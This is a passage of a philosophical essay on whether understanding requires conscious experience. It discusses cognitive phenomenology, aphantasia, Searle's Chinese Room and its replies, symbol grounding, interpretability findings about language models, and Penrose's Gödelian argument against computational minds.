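Mental images, such as those of discs and tomatoes, explain little about abstract thought. Many people who connect thought with experience therefore believe in *cognitive phenomenology*, a felt character of thinking or understanding that is not sensation, imagery, inner speech or emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horgan and Tienson hold that conscious beliefs and desires have a feel inseparable from their content, and they rely mainly on detailed descriptions of what thinking is like. Bourget needs a more modest claim, because his theory requires such experiences only for contents we actually grasp.

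The usual evidence consists of pairs of cases in which what someone understands changes and, as far as possible, nothing else does.

- **A news broadcast in French.** One listener speaks French and the other speaks only English. The same sounds reach both, but listening seems to be a very different experience for each.
- **"Visiting relatives can be boring."** The sentence can mean that it is boring to go and see relatives, or that relatives who come to stay are boring. When you switch from one reading to the other, the words remain the same and something seems to change.
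- **The chiliagon and the megagon.** These polygons have a thousand sides and a million sides. Anyone who tries to picture either will end up with something like a circle, but thinking about one does not seem the same as thinking about the other.

Opponents usually accept that the experiences differ but deny that understanding has a feel of its own. Jesse Prinz, like Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, attributes whatever is felt in a thought to the images that come with it, including the sound of words in inner speech. Michael Tye and Briggs Wright also include emotions and bodily sensations. This reply explains the broadcast example well. The French speaker hears separate words where the English speaker hears a continuous stream. She may also picture the flooded street in the report and worry about a cousin who lives there.

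The other two cases are more carefully controlled, but neither clearly keeps both the words and the images the same. The two readings of the sentence about relatives share the same words, but one may suggest a long drive and the other an uncle on the sofa. The polygons produce similar images but are described in different words. The word "billion" allows a better test, because it used to mean a million million in Britain and now means a thousand million, and nobody can picture either quantity. A reader can take "the debt is a billion pounds" first in one sense and then in the other. Some readers may notice a difference that does not come from images or words, but it is much fainter than in the French case, and others will notice nothing.

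Wilson had the same difficulty when he looked for a feel specific to his thought about George Bush and found none that consistently accompanied it. Bourget explains such reports by arguing that we should expect most cognitive experiences to pass unnoticed, because noticing an experience takes memory and attention, and we use thoughts mostly to deal with the world. He may be right, but if introspection misses most of these experiences, it is also less reliable when it seems to find one, and the contrast cases depend on introspection.

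People with *aphantasia* have little or no ability to form mental images. In *What can aphantasia tell us about conscious thought?*, Lennon asks readers how many windows their kitchen has. Most people picture the kitchen and count, but some can answer without an image. Lennon argues that some people with aphantasia still have conscious thoughts. If so, the felt character of those thoughts can't consist of imagery. Krempel (2025), in *Aphantasia, Unsymbolized Thinking and Conscious Thought*, gives two kinds of evidence against the imagery view: total aphantasia, which affects every sense, and "unsymbolized" thinking, in which people experience a thought without any imagery.

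Phillips suggests in *Aphantasia reimagined* that people with aphantasia may lack images of how objects look but keep spatial imagery, which the standard vividness questionnaires don't measure. Spatial imagery could explain how they count the windows, but it less naturally explains how they think that a tax is unfair. For thoughts like this, an opponent can use Block's distinction and say that the person can access and report the thought, but that it has no feel. Aphantasia therefore gives good reason to doubt that every conscious thought involves imagery, but it does not show that thoughts without imagery are felt.

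### When the feeling is wrong

Even if understanding has a typical feel, that feel might be only a sign of understanding, as feeling full is a sign of having eaten. Lavazza (2016), in *James' "Fringe" and "Qualia of Meaning"*, describes feelings that seem to work this way. He calls them *qualia of meaning*, and people express them in remarks such as "now it's all clear" or "I feel like I'm on the right track". He compares them with what the psychologist William James called the "fringe" of thought, which includes the feeling of having a word on the tip of your tongue. That feeling can help you reject wrong words before you find the right one. On Lavazza's account, such feelings accompany and guide thinking, which they could do without being what understanding is.

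Experiences of insight can also mislead. According to Lavazza, Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber describe the "aha" experience as one that comes suddenly, makes the solution easy to process, feels good, and tends to convince people that the solution is true. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tried to separate this conviction from any reason for it. They showed 300 participants true and false statements that each contained a scrambled word, such as "lithium", which gave no evidence for the statement when unscrambled. Participants rated statements as more true when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false, and the effect was particularly strong when they reported an aha moment. However, the study measured belief, not whether people thought they understood.

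Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after participants wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Most of us have used a zip thousands of times and can easily picture one, but we find out how little we understand it only when we try to explain it.

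These results do not refute Bourget's theory, because it does not identify grasping with a general feeling of understanding, but they do raise a problem for his method. His cases depend partly on people noticing that they now "get it", a kind of judgement that Rozenblit and Keil found to be unreliable. Tara's drawing shows how it could go wrong. The sun has 1.3 million times the earth's volume, so it is about 109 times as wide (109³ is roughly 1.3 million). If a careless illustrator had made it only 50 times as wide, its volume would be too small by a factor of about ten, but Tara would probably have been just as impressed. Bourget can say that the careless drawing gives her a poorer grasp because it presents the wrong relation. But she can't tell this from how the drawing strikes her, and the simplest way for anyone else to find out is to ask her to pick the accurate drawing out of a set.

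This is a test of what Tara can do, so it brings back the abilities account, in a broader form than the one Bourget criticises, which concerns skill in inference. Some physicalists say that what Mary gains on leaving her room is a set of abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red. An ability to imagine red is an ability to have a certain experience, so for colours this view is close to Bourget's own account of what Mary keeps while she sleeps. The two accounts differ over mechanisms. Suppose a plumber knows which valve in a heating system to close, what would happen if another failed, and how to repair both. On the abilities account, she understands the system whatever she is experiencing. On Bourget's, she grasps it only to the extent that her thoughts draw on experiences, perhaps of water under pressure or of a diagram. His clearest examples of skill without grasp concern how something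 looks or how big it is, so they don't show whether someone who could predict a heating system's every fault could still fail to grasp it.

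## The argument that manipulating symbols cannot produce understanding

The plumber's case leaves open whether someone could do everything a person with understanding does and still not understand. John Searle described what he took to be such a case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes. When characters come in, the rules tell him which ones to send back. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, even though he doesn't know which character means "hamburger".

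His target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, who had written programs that answered questions about simple stories and who claimed that the programs understood them. Searle gave the name *strong AI* to the general view that a suitably programmed computer really understands language and has other mental abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument against it roughly as follows:

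1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese by doing so.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion is narrow, because it is only the exclusion claim applied to language. In 1984 Searle gave a broader argument:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
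3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantic content nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise, which applies to far more than computers that converse. Many cognitive scientists think that human thought consists of operations on symbols. If Searle is right, those operations alone cannot give our thoughts their content. He also points to the formal systems that logicians study, whose symbols, like the Ks and Ms, have no meaning until somebody gives them one.

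Several critics object that a running computer is more than syntax. Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody weakens the 1984 argument more than the original one, because the man in the room actually runs the program and still doesn't understand Chinese.

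Searle later argued that whether something is running a program depends on how an observer describes it. On his view, someone could match the molecules moving in a wall to the steps of WordStar, an early word processor. Block and John Haugeland reply that the wall is not running WordStar. If a typist pressed a different key, a computer running WordStar would go through a different series of states appropriate to that key, but the wall would not. This reply seems right, because a running program is a real causal process. The fact that a logician's symbols need an interpreter therefore doesn't show that a computer's states need one too.

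### From understanding to consciousness

Intentionality was part of Searle's argument from the start, while consciousness became prominent later. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, he describes a person who runs the program without having "the relevant intentionality", and he claims that anything able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. In 2010 he wrote that the room had shown that running a program is not by itself sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". By then he also held the connection principle, which ties every intentional state to consciousness.

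According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 argument does not directly support this later description. The man in the room is conscious the whole time. He sees the characters and consciously follows the English rules. He lacks only an understanding of Chinese, so his case is not direct evidence about whether running a program could produce consciousness. Even if understanding requires consciousness, a lack of understanding does not show a lack of consciousness. To conclude that the program produces no consciousness, Searle would have to assume that any consciousness it produced would include an experience of understanding Chinese, and that the man would be the one to have it.

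In the original argument, experience serves only as evidence for the second premise. We imagine being the man, and it seems obvious that we wouldn't understand the characters. Larry Hauser objects that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but there could be exceptions. Searle could rule these out by adding the premise that understanding must be accessible to consciousness. But he doesn't need such a controversial premise to defend his claim that the man doesn't understand Chinese, because the man can't translate a single word or fetch a hamburger when someone asks for one in Chinese. Even someone who thinks experience has nothing to do with meaning can accept these failures of ability as evidence.

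Other critics distrust the intuition that Searle's thought experiment prompts. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker adds that the magnet makes waves too slow for us to see. In his view, Searle has similarly slowed down a computation until we no longer recognise it as understanding. Speed is probably irrelevant to understanding, though. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

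*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) raises a different worry, that the man knows too much. He understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it. A computer's processor has no such knowledge, and nothing inside it reads the rules. Searle's supporters might say that if the man can't learn Chinese with these advantages, a processor certainly can't. But by putting a person in the processor's place, Searle encourages us to look for understanding in him and ignore the rest of the room.

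### Who would understand the Chinese

Defenders of the *systems reply* accept that the man understands no Chinese but attribute the understanding to a larger system, which includes the rulebook, the stored characters, his notes and the man himself, whom they regard as only its central processor. Margaret Boden points out that we say people understand English, not that their brains do, so we shouldn't expect a component of the system to understand Chinese.

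The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives Searle's main answer to the systems reply. In it, the man memorises the rules and the stored characters, does all the work in his head, and leaves the room. He can now chat with people in the street, and no part of the system is outside him, but he still doesn't know which sound or character means "hamburger". In a letter that a critic quoted in The New York Review of Books, Searle insisted that the rules and notes were just "bits of paper", which add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also thinks that Searle's argument defeats the systems reply.

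The critic answered that nobody had claimed that the larger system gives the man himself any new powers. Jack Copeland adds that something inside a person can do what the person cannot. On his account, parts of your brain solve tensor equations when you catch a cricket ball, even if you have never heard of a tensor. Similarly, a system inside the man's head might understand Chinese although he doesn't. Searle's answer works only if the man must understand whatever a system inside him understands, and Copeland's example gives us reason to doubt this. The example doesn't show that the memorised system understands anything, but Searle had the burden of showing that it doesn't.

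The *virtual mind reply* holds that running the program might create a new mind that is neither the man nor the whole system, much as one games console can run several characters with different abilities. In support, David Cole argues that if someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer will not give Searle's height or say what he ate, because his beliefs and memories have no influence on it.

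Cole then imagines a room that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions, the Korean answers express another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If these are two minds, they can't both be the man or both be the whole system, because they would then be the same mind and share all their properties. This still allows one of them to be the man or the system, but there is no reason to favour one mind over the other.

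Harnad dismisses virtual minds as a desperate resort to metaphysics. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that the man's work could produce an understanding that does not affect his consciousness. Tim Maudlin replies that Searle has done nothing to rule out two minds existing in the same place at once. Chalmers likewise thinks the man's experiences are irrelevant, because he merely helps the causal process along.

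The Korean example is weaker as evidence that any new mind exists. A novelist can write letters from two characters who contradict each other about everything without creating two people, and Searle would say that the answers in the room are just as empty. But Cole needs to claim only that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, the man is not the one who has it. If that is correct, we can't settle whether there is any understanding by asking the man. Both replies therefore expose the same gap in the numbered argument. The second premise implies that the man doesn't come to understand Chinese, but the conclusion requires that nothing else does either.

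### Sensors and a Chinese dictionary

Defenders of the robot reply, who would give the computer a body, concede more to Searle than defenders of the systems and virtual mind replies do. Searle answers by adding to the room a paper tape of digits from a video camera and a longer rulebook for handling them. Nobody tells the man where the digits come from. They give him more work but don't help him learn what a hamburger is.

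Jerry Fodor agreed in 1980 that running the right program is not sufficient for having beliefs, but he replied that Searle had shown only that a man reading a tape is the wrong kind of causal link between a symbol and the world. Another kind might be the right one, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. Critics also question whether the man is the person whose understanding matters. Suppose the robot goes on a rampage through Tokyo while he sits in its head following his rules. We wouldn't find him guilty, because he didn't commit the rampage. Similarly, the robot's remarks might not be his.

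Harnad treated the missing link between symbols and what they mean as a problem to solve. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts that he asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain it with his example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to.

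Suppose a tiny dictionary defines four invented words using only one another. It defines *blen* in terms of *dorv* and *misk*, *dorv* in terms of *blen*, *misk* in terms of *dorv*, and *tep* in terms of *blen* and *misk*. A reader who knows none of the words can look them up forever without learning what any of them means. But if a friend teaches her *dorv* with examples, she can work out *misk* from its definition, then *blen*, and finally *tep*. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, examines how many words of a real dictionary a reader would need to know before she could learn the rest this way. According to the paper, people almost certainly learn those first words by relying on their ability to pick out the things the words refer to, using their senses and movements.

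Harnad's problem differs from Searle's in two ways. Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad's concerns only systems that work with discrete symbols, whereas Searle's criticism also applies to neural networks. Harnad also thinks his problem can be solved. He proposes a hybrid system in which a neural network learns to recognise categories of objects and events, and the basic symbols name those categories. The system can then combine these symbols to form others, so if it can recognise houses and boats, it can learn "houseboat" from a description.

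On a causal account of meaning, sensors would complete the solution. Roughly, a system has a concept of kiwis on this account if it uses some internal state to represent kiwis and that state has the right causal connection to them. A camera and suitable training could supply the connection, and neither the robot nor anybody else has to be aware that the state has a meaning. A causal theorist can therefore agree that the man doesn't know what the digits on his tape stand for but deny that this matters, because their meaning depends on the robot's connection to kiwis, not on what the man knows.

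According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad argued in 2012 that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. The robot could say "kiwi" whenever it saw one, and explain that kiwis can't fly, without experiencing anything. *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* (Masi, 2026) quotes Harnad's contrast between "inert words on a page" and the consciously meaningful words in our heads. Harnad still treats symbol grounding and why brains produce experience as separate problems. On his view, a causal connection could determine what the robot's words refer to, but it wouldn't give the robot any experience of meaning something by them.

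Followers of Wittgenstein doubt that such a feeling matters to understanding. Suppose someone asked you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answered "12", but you had the experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14. If the feeling determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question and somehow got the answer right. If this happened every time, it would be more natural to say that you understood the questions and had odd experiences. Harnad can reply that he is adding feeling to grounding, not replacing grounding with it, so the feeling doesn't have to determine which numbers you understood. But he would then have to explain what the feeling contributes.

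Evolution raises a related difficulty. Natural selection depends on what creatures do, so if a creature without feeling could do everything that one with feeling does, selection would not have favoured the one with feeling. This makes the existence of understanding of Harnad's kind puzzling, but doesn't disprove it. Blood is red because of the chemistry that lets it carry oxygen, and the colour didn't have to be useful in itself. Experience might similarly come with the kind of brain that selection favoured for other reasons.

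### Masi's conscious-semantics thesis

Masi considers the grounding problem part of the problem of experience, and thinks Harnad was wrong to separate the two. He distinguishes *operational* competence with meaning, the ability to use symbols well, from *intrinsic* understanding, in which the symbols mean something to the system using them. His *conscious-semantics thesis* is that intrinsic meaning plausibly requires phenomenal consciousness.

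Masi considers three ways to improve a machine and argues that none of them explains why its symbols should mean anything to it. The first is better performance, which shows only that the machine uses the symbols more skilfully. The second is training on human feedback. Mollo and Millière argue that this training can partly connect a language model's internal states to the world. Masi answers that the people who give the feedback supply the connection, so we still need to know how their brains make it. The third is a body with sensors. Masi argues that the sensors would add a huge dictionary of pixels and mathematical functions to the machine's dictionary of words, and he sees no reason why the second dictionary should mean anything to the machine if the first doesn't.

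The argument about sensors resembles Searle's paper tape argument, but Masi adds that the missing element is conscious experience. He thinks we understand "wet" because we have felt water, and that a chemist's description of the molecule cannot replace that experience. For abstract ideas such as justice, where no sensation seems to fit, he appeals to a "perception of meaning", which he considers a quale in its own right.

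Masi recognises that causal and biological theories have some explanatory value, but objects that they do not explain felt significance. A theorist might say that a frog's brain state represents flies because such states helped the frog's ancestors catch them. Masi will ask why flies should *matter* to the frog in a way it can feel. That is a good question, but the theorist was trying to explain why the state is about flies rather than pebbles. A theory of meaning that leaves out feeling is defective only if meaning includes feeling. Masi thinks it does, but this is a premise of his argument, not a conclusion he draws from the failure of other theories. A causal theorist can reject that premise and still accept everything he says about robots.

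He also cites evidence from Project Prakash, which treated children in India who had been blind from birth. When the children, aged 8 to 17, gained sight, they struggled at first to recognise by eye objects they knew by touch. They improved within days. Masi takes this to show that meaning comes from connecting different kinds of experience. But the children had visual experiences as soon as they could see, and they lacked only a connection between what they saw and what they had touched. The results suggest that having an experience is not enough to make sense of it. They don't show whether a system could make similar connections with no experience at all.

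Masi lists many mistakes by language models, but says they don't prove that the models lack consciousness or intrinsic meaning. He also hopes that a glaringly irrational mistake could one day be the basis of a test for real understanding. This hope is hard to reconcile with his concept of "functional AGI", a machine that behaves indistinguishably from us but has no experience, because such a machine, if it is possible, would pass any test based on mistakes.

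He doesn't claim that conscious machines are impossible, so the thesis supports the exclusion claim only if we also assume that running a program is not sufficient for experience. The Chinese Room can't establish that assumption, because the man running the program is already conscious.

### Rules that nobody wrote

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room as useless, partly because a program that could converse as the room does seemed like science fiction. Language models have made such a program much easier to believe in, but they don't work much like Searle's rulebook. Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* argues that the room persuades us largely because of two features that modern systems lack. First, somebody wrote the rules in advance, for symbols whose only relations to one another are those in the book. Second, the man in the room can't tell what he is working on, so a question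 about grief is no different to him from one about rivers.

To show that learning systems lack the first feature, Kim cites Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it a picture of the board, coordinates, or written rules describing the layout, yet it developed an internal representation that matched the eight-by-eight board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that language models trained on text had internal representations of where places are on the map, which nobody had written in as rules either. Altering the relevant parts of a model systematically changed its answers about location.

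The evidence about the second feature is weaker. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, inserted the activity pattern for a concept such as "telescopes" into a model and checked whether the model reported it. The most capable model did so about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, clearly more often than when Lindsey inserted random patterns. Kim notes that the work had not been independently peer reviewed. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 other models and found no sign that they had special access to their own knowledge of language.

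Kim proposes replacing the question of whether a system understands with three others: how well its internal states capture the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. He rates the man in the room near zero on the first two but high on the third, because the man is conscious. He concludes that Searle's example actually shows that experience alone is not enough for understanding. Language models do much better than the man on the first question and a little better on the second, and Kim leaves open whether they have experiences.

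Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) argue in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* that learned models and hand-written rules both come down to sequences of steps that a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, could carry out. We can explain everything such a system does without mentioning meaning. If they are right, learning changes nothing important, and Searle could replace his rulebook with a trained network and do its arithmetic by hand without coming to understand Chinese.

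Kim can accept this, since he claims only to have weakened the intuition, not refuted the argument. His evidence helps defenders of the systems reply more than it helps anyone who thinks the man understands. If the numbers on the man's desk contain something like a map of the world, it is less obvious that nothing in the room except the man could understand anything. But Kim is probably too harsh on the original rulebook. A book that could answer any question in Chinese would have to give correct answers about which cities lie north of others, so it too would need to contain something equivalent to a map.

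His conclusion about experience needs a similar correction. The man experiences shapes, paper and English instructions, but none of these experiences is connected with what the Chinese sentences mean. Bourget holds that understanding requires experiences that form part of the thought the person is trying to grasp, and Masi holds that it requires experience of the things the words describe, so neither would expect the man's experiences to help him understand. The room is a counterexample only to the claim that any experience is enough for understanding, which neither makes.

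## The argument that mathematical insight escapes every algorithm

Searle grants that the program in his room could answer as well as a native speaker and denies only that running it produces understanding. Roger Penrose makes the bolder claim that people who understand mathematics can do something no program could. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) held that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a machine that lacked genuine understanding. His main evidence is a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If the argument works, it supports the exclusion claim without relying on what we imagine about a man in a room. Penrose also draws a conclusion about consciousness from it.

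### A true sentence with no proof

A formal system for arithmetic has starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving other statements from them. One axiom of Peano Arithmetic, the standard system, is that zero does not come directly after any number. A *proof* is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A machine can check a proof because the rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols.

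A system is *consistent* if it never contains proofs of both a statement and its negation. Consistency is the minimum requirement, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent system contains proofs of everything, including 0 = 1. A system is *complete* if every statement in its language has either a proof or a disproof. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, as Koellner (2018) points out in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. But according to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has some statement with neither a proof nor a disproof. Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to show that the statement has no disproof, but the argument about minds uses only the fact that it has no proof.

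Call the system F. In outline, the reasoning runs:

1. Give every statement and every proof in F its own code number, much as a computer stores any text as a string of digits.
2. The claim that a certain list of statements proves a certain statement is now a claim about two numbers, and F contains enough arithmetic to settle it by calculation.
3. Construct a statement G about numbers that, once decoded, means "G has no proof in F".
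4. Suppose G had a proof in F. Checking the proof would be a calculation, so F would also contain a proof that G has a proof. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent.
5. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F. This is exactly what G means, so G is true.

G resembles "This sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. G avoids this contradiction because a statement can be true without having a proof in F.

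Anyone who knows that F is consistent can therefore know that G is true. But as Chalmers (1995) notes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, F can itself prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. The only missing step is a proof that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So a person who sees that G is true has an advantage over F only in knowing that F is consistent.

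We could add G to F as a new axiom, but the larger system would have its own Gödel sentence. A program can keep adding axioms this way, even after infinitely many additions. But in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Feferman (1995) agrees with Penrose that no algorithm fixed in advance can carry the process through all its later stages. So when mathematicians accept new axioms, they can seem to be inventing rules that their old rules would not have produced, which would be an example of the imagination claim.

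### Computations that never stop

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose uses a version of the theorem that goes back to Turing. Some computations never stop. Suppose a computer goes through the multiples of a number *n* until it finds an odd one. If *n* is 3, it stops immediately. If *n* is 4, we can tell that it will go through 4, 8, 12 and so on forever, because every multiple of an even number is even. It is much harder to tell whether some other computations stop, so a general method for recognising endless ones would be valuable.

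We can number all the computations that act on a single whole number, and write C<sub>q</sub>(n) for computation number *q* applied to *n*. We then suppose that an algorithm A takes *q* and *n*, and stops only if C<sub>q</sub>(n) never stops. If A stops, this establishes that C<sub>q</sub>(n) is endless. A doesn't have to stop for every endless computation. It only has to be *sound*, which means that it never stops if C<sub>q</sub>(n) stops.

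1. Use A only on cases where the two numbers are the same. If A(n,n) stops, then C<sub>n</sub>(n) never stops.
2. A(n,n) depends on just one number, so it must be somewhere in the numbered list. Call its place *k*. Then A(n,n) is the same computation as C<sub>k</sub>(n), whatever *n* is.
3. Let *n* be *k*. Then A(k,k) is the same computation as C<sub>k</sub>(k).
4. If A(k,k) stopped, C<sub>k</sub>(k) would never stop, by step 1. But they are the same computation, so it would both stop and never stop.
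5. So A(k,k) never stops, and neither does C<sub>k</sub>(k).

We now know that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never stops. A cannot establish this, because it would have to stop to do so. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument* because, in a table with a row for each computation and a column for each number, the cases where a computation is applied to its own number lie on the diagonal.

A second program could follow the same five steps. Given *k* and the information that A is sound, it could print "C<sub>k</sub>(k) never stops". The argument therefore shows only that whoever knows that A is sound knows something that A cannot establish. Penrose concludes that human mathematicians do not discover truths by an algorithm that they could know to be sound. He observes that none of the nine commentators he was answering had disputed this conclusion.

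### From the theorem to awareness

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem in this way before Penrose. In 1961 he argued that it shows that the human mind is not a Turing machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Hilary Putnam (1995), in a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, contrasts the two men's conclusions. Lucas apparently thought that the mind has little to do with the physics and chemistry of the brain, whereas Penrose thinks that something non-computable happens in the brain and that we need new physics to explain it.

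Penrose's route from the theorem to consciousness has four steps:

1. Mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm that they could know to be sound.
2. They do not rely on any other algorithm either, so mathematical understanding is not computable.
3. Understanding requires awareness.
4. So awareness is not computable.

The theorem supports the first step, at least for ideal mathematicians who make no mistakes. The second rests on Penrose's judgement that the remaining possibilities are far-fetched. The third is a version of the meaning claim, and the theorem has no bearing on it. Penrose treats understanding as a manifestation of consciousness and says people seem to need their conscious minds to tell whether a proof is correct. But a mathematician may need only access consciousness, and even Bourget allows that the processing behind abstract reasoning could in principle be unconscious.

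The fourth step does not follow from the others. Writing a great novel requires literacy, and no school can teach people to write great novels, but schools can teach literacy. Similarly, understanding might require awareness but be non-computable because of something else it requires. The argument linking the meaning and exclusion claims was valid, but it ran in the other direction, from a lack of experience to a lack of understanding. Penrose needs the further claim that awareness is the non-computable ingredient. According to Plus Magazine, he treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms in his book, which makes the missing claim easy to overlook.

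Penrose also asks how we could know that a system is sound without understanding what its symbols mean and seeing that its axioms are true of the things they stand for. Feferman answers that logicians sometimes show that one system is consistent if another is, and that they can have better reasons to trust the second. They have justified much of everyday mathematics this way, without assuming that arbitrary infinite sets exist. This weakens Penrose's point but does not remove the role of meaning, because someone still needs a reason to trust the second system.

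### Whether we could know our own algorithm

If a sound algorithm produces all the mathematics that human beings could ever prove, the theorem implies that we could never prove the algorithm sound. Gödel recognised this possibility, and in 1951 he concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems we could never settle by proof. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine but did not think he could prove it.

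Putnam explains why we might be unable to tell that our own algorithm was sound. A program as long as the New York telephone book might generate only rules that we can see to be sound, but be too complicated for anyone to see that it does so. Chalmers adds that the program might not look like a logical system. It might simulate a whole brain, take in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program.

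Penrose accepts that such an algorithm is logically possible but considers it very unlikely. He says mathematicians are really doing what they think they are doing, not blindly following rules they could never understand. He also asks where the algorithm could have come from. It would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory leave open, and such questions made no difference to our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computable ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. But selection could equally have favoured a general learning algorithm, which helped people to track animals and later to study sets.

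He replies that even if the product of learning were too complicated to understand, we could know the procedures that led to it and use them to construct the corresponding formal system. Putnam's objection still applies, because we could construct the system without seeing that it is sound. Similarly, we might know exactly how a school teaches its pupils without knowing whether everything they will write in an exam is true.

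Judging whether a system is consistent can also be extremely hard. Koellner gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If we add the hypothesis to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom, the result is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Anyone who could judge the consistency of every system could therefore settle the hypothesis, as well as every question about whether a computation stops. No algorithm can do that, so we can't assume that people can when arguing that they surpass every algorithm.

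Koellner then sets out precise principles about truth, machines and what an ideal human mind could prove. The principles assume a lot in Penrose's favor. For example, the ideal mind knows every truth of basic logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. William Reinhardt proved that even under these principles, the ideal mind could have exactly the same mathematical output as some Turing machine. Timothy Carlson proved that the mind could also know this about itself, though it cannot know which machine it matches, much as you can know that somebody has found your wallet without knowing who. Penrose therefore needs some further principle to rule out that we are machines, although these results don't show that we are.

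### Mathematicians who make mistakes

Mathematicians contradict themselves and one another. A program that imitated them perfectly would therefore be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem would not apply to it. Penrose replies that mathematical errors are correctable. Alfred Kempe's attempted proof that four colours are enough for any map was wrong, but it contributed an important idea to the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. Penrose thinks we recognise mistakes by comparing our arguments with an ideal of correct proof, and he asks how purely computational beings could have access to an ideal that no computation can capture.

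Chalmers does not base his objection to Penrose on human error. If error were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, our ability to see that certain Gödel sentences are true would depend on our reasoning being unsound, which he finds implausible. Putnam thinks error matters because simulating people who change their minds would require a program that can revise its conclusions, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

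A simple program shows how much difference it makes to allow revised answers. Given any computation, the program immediately answers "never stops", then runs the computation and withdraws that answer if the computation stops. It revises each answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. The diagonal argument shows that no algorithm can get every case right without ever revising an answer. The program doesn't show which of its answers are final, and a mathematician with a proof often can tell. Still, it answers Penrose's question, because it shows that a purely computational system can approach an ideal that no algorithm could reach without revising its answers.

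Penrose's argument also concerns what mathematicians could prove in principle, given unlimited time and patience. Putnam objects that working out how an ideal mathematician would reason is different from finding the program an actual brain runs. Even if no algorithm could match the ideal mathematician, actual mathematicians might still be computational and fall short of that ideal.

This makes the argument hard to test. Tim Maudlin points out that a person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose replies that astronomers have made only finitely many observations of the planets and can still infer laws from them. The reply is reasonable, but rival laws of motion predict different observations, whereas Penrose cannot name a mathematical question that people can answer and every program must get wrong, because for any one question some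 program prints the right answer. In 1996 he did not believe that a computer could manage the fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation of a fictional robot in his book. Language models now can, and AI systems also produce new mathematics. But no finite number of successes could refute a claim about everything that an ideal mathematician could prove.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose complained that almost all the commentators had missed the central new argument of his 1994 book. It does not require anyone to look at an algorithm and see that it is sound. Instead, a mathematician reasons from a supposition:

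1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof available to human beings. For short, suppose that "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so if I am F, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". If I am F, this axiom is true, so F′ is also sound.
4. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. F′ has no proof of its own Gödel sentence. But F′ is supposed to include all my methods, together with the supposition that I am using.
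6. I have therefore seen something that is beyond F′, so I am not F.

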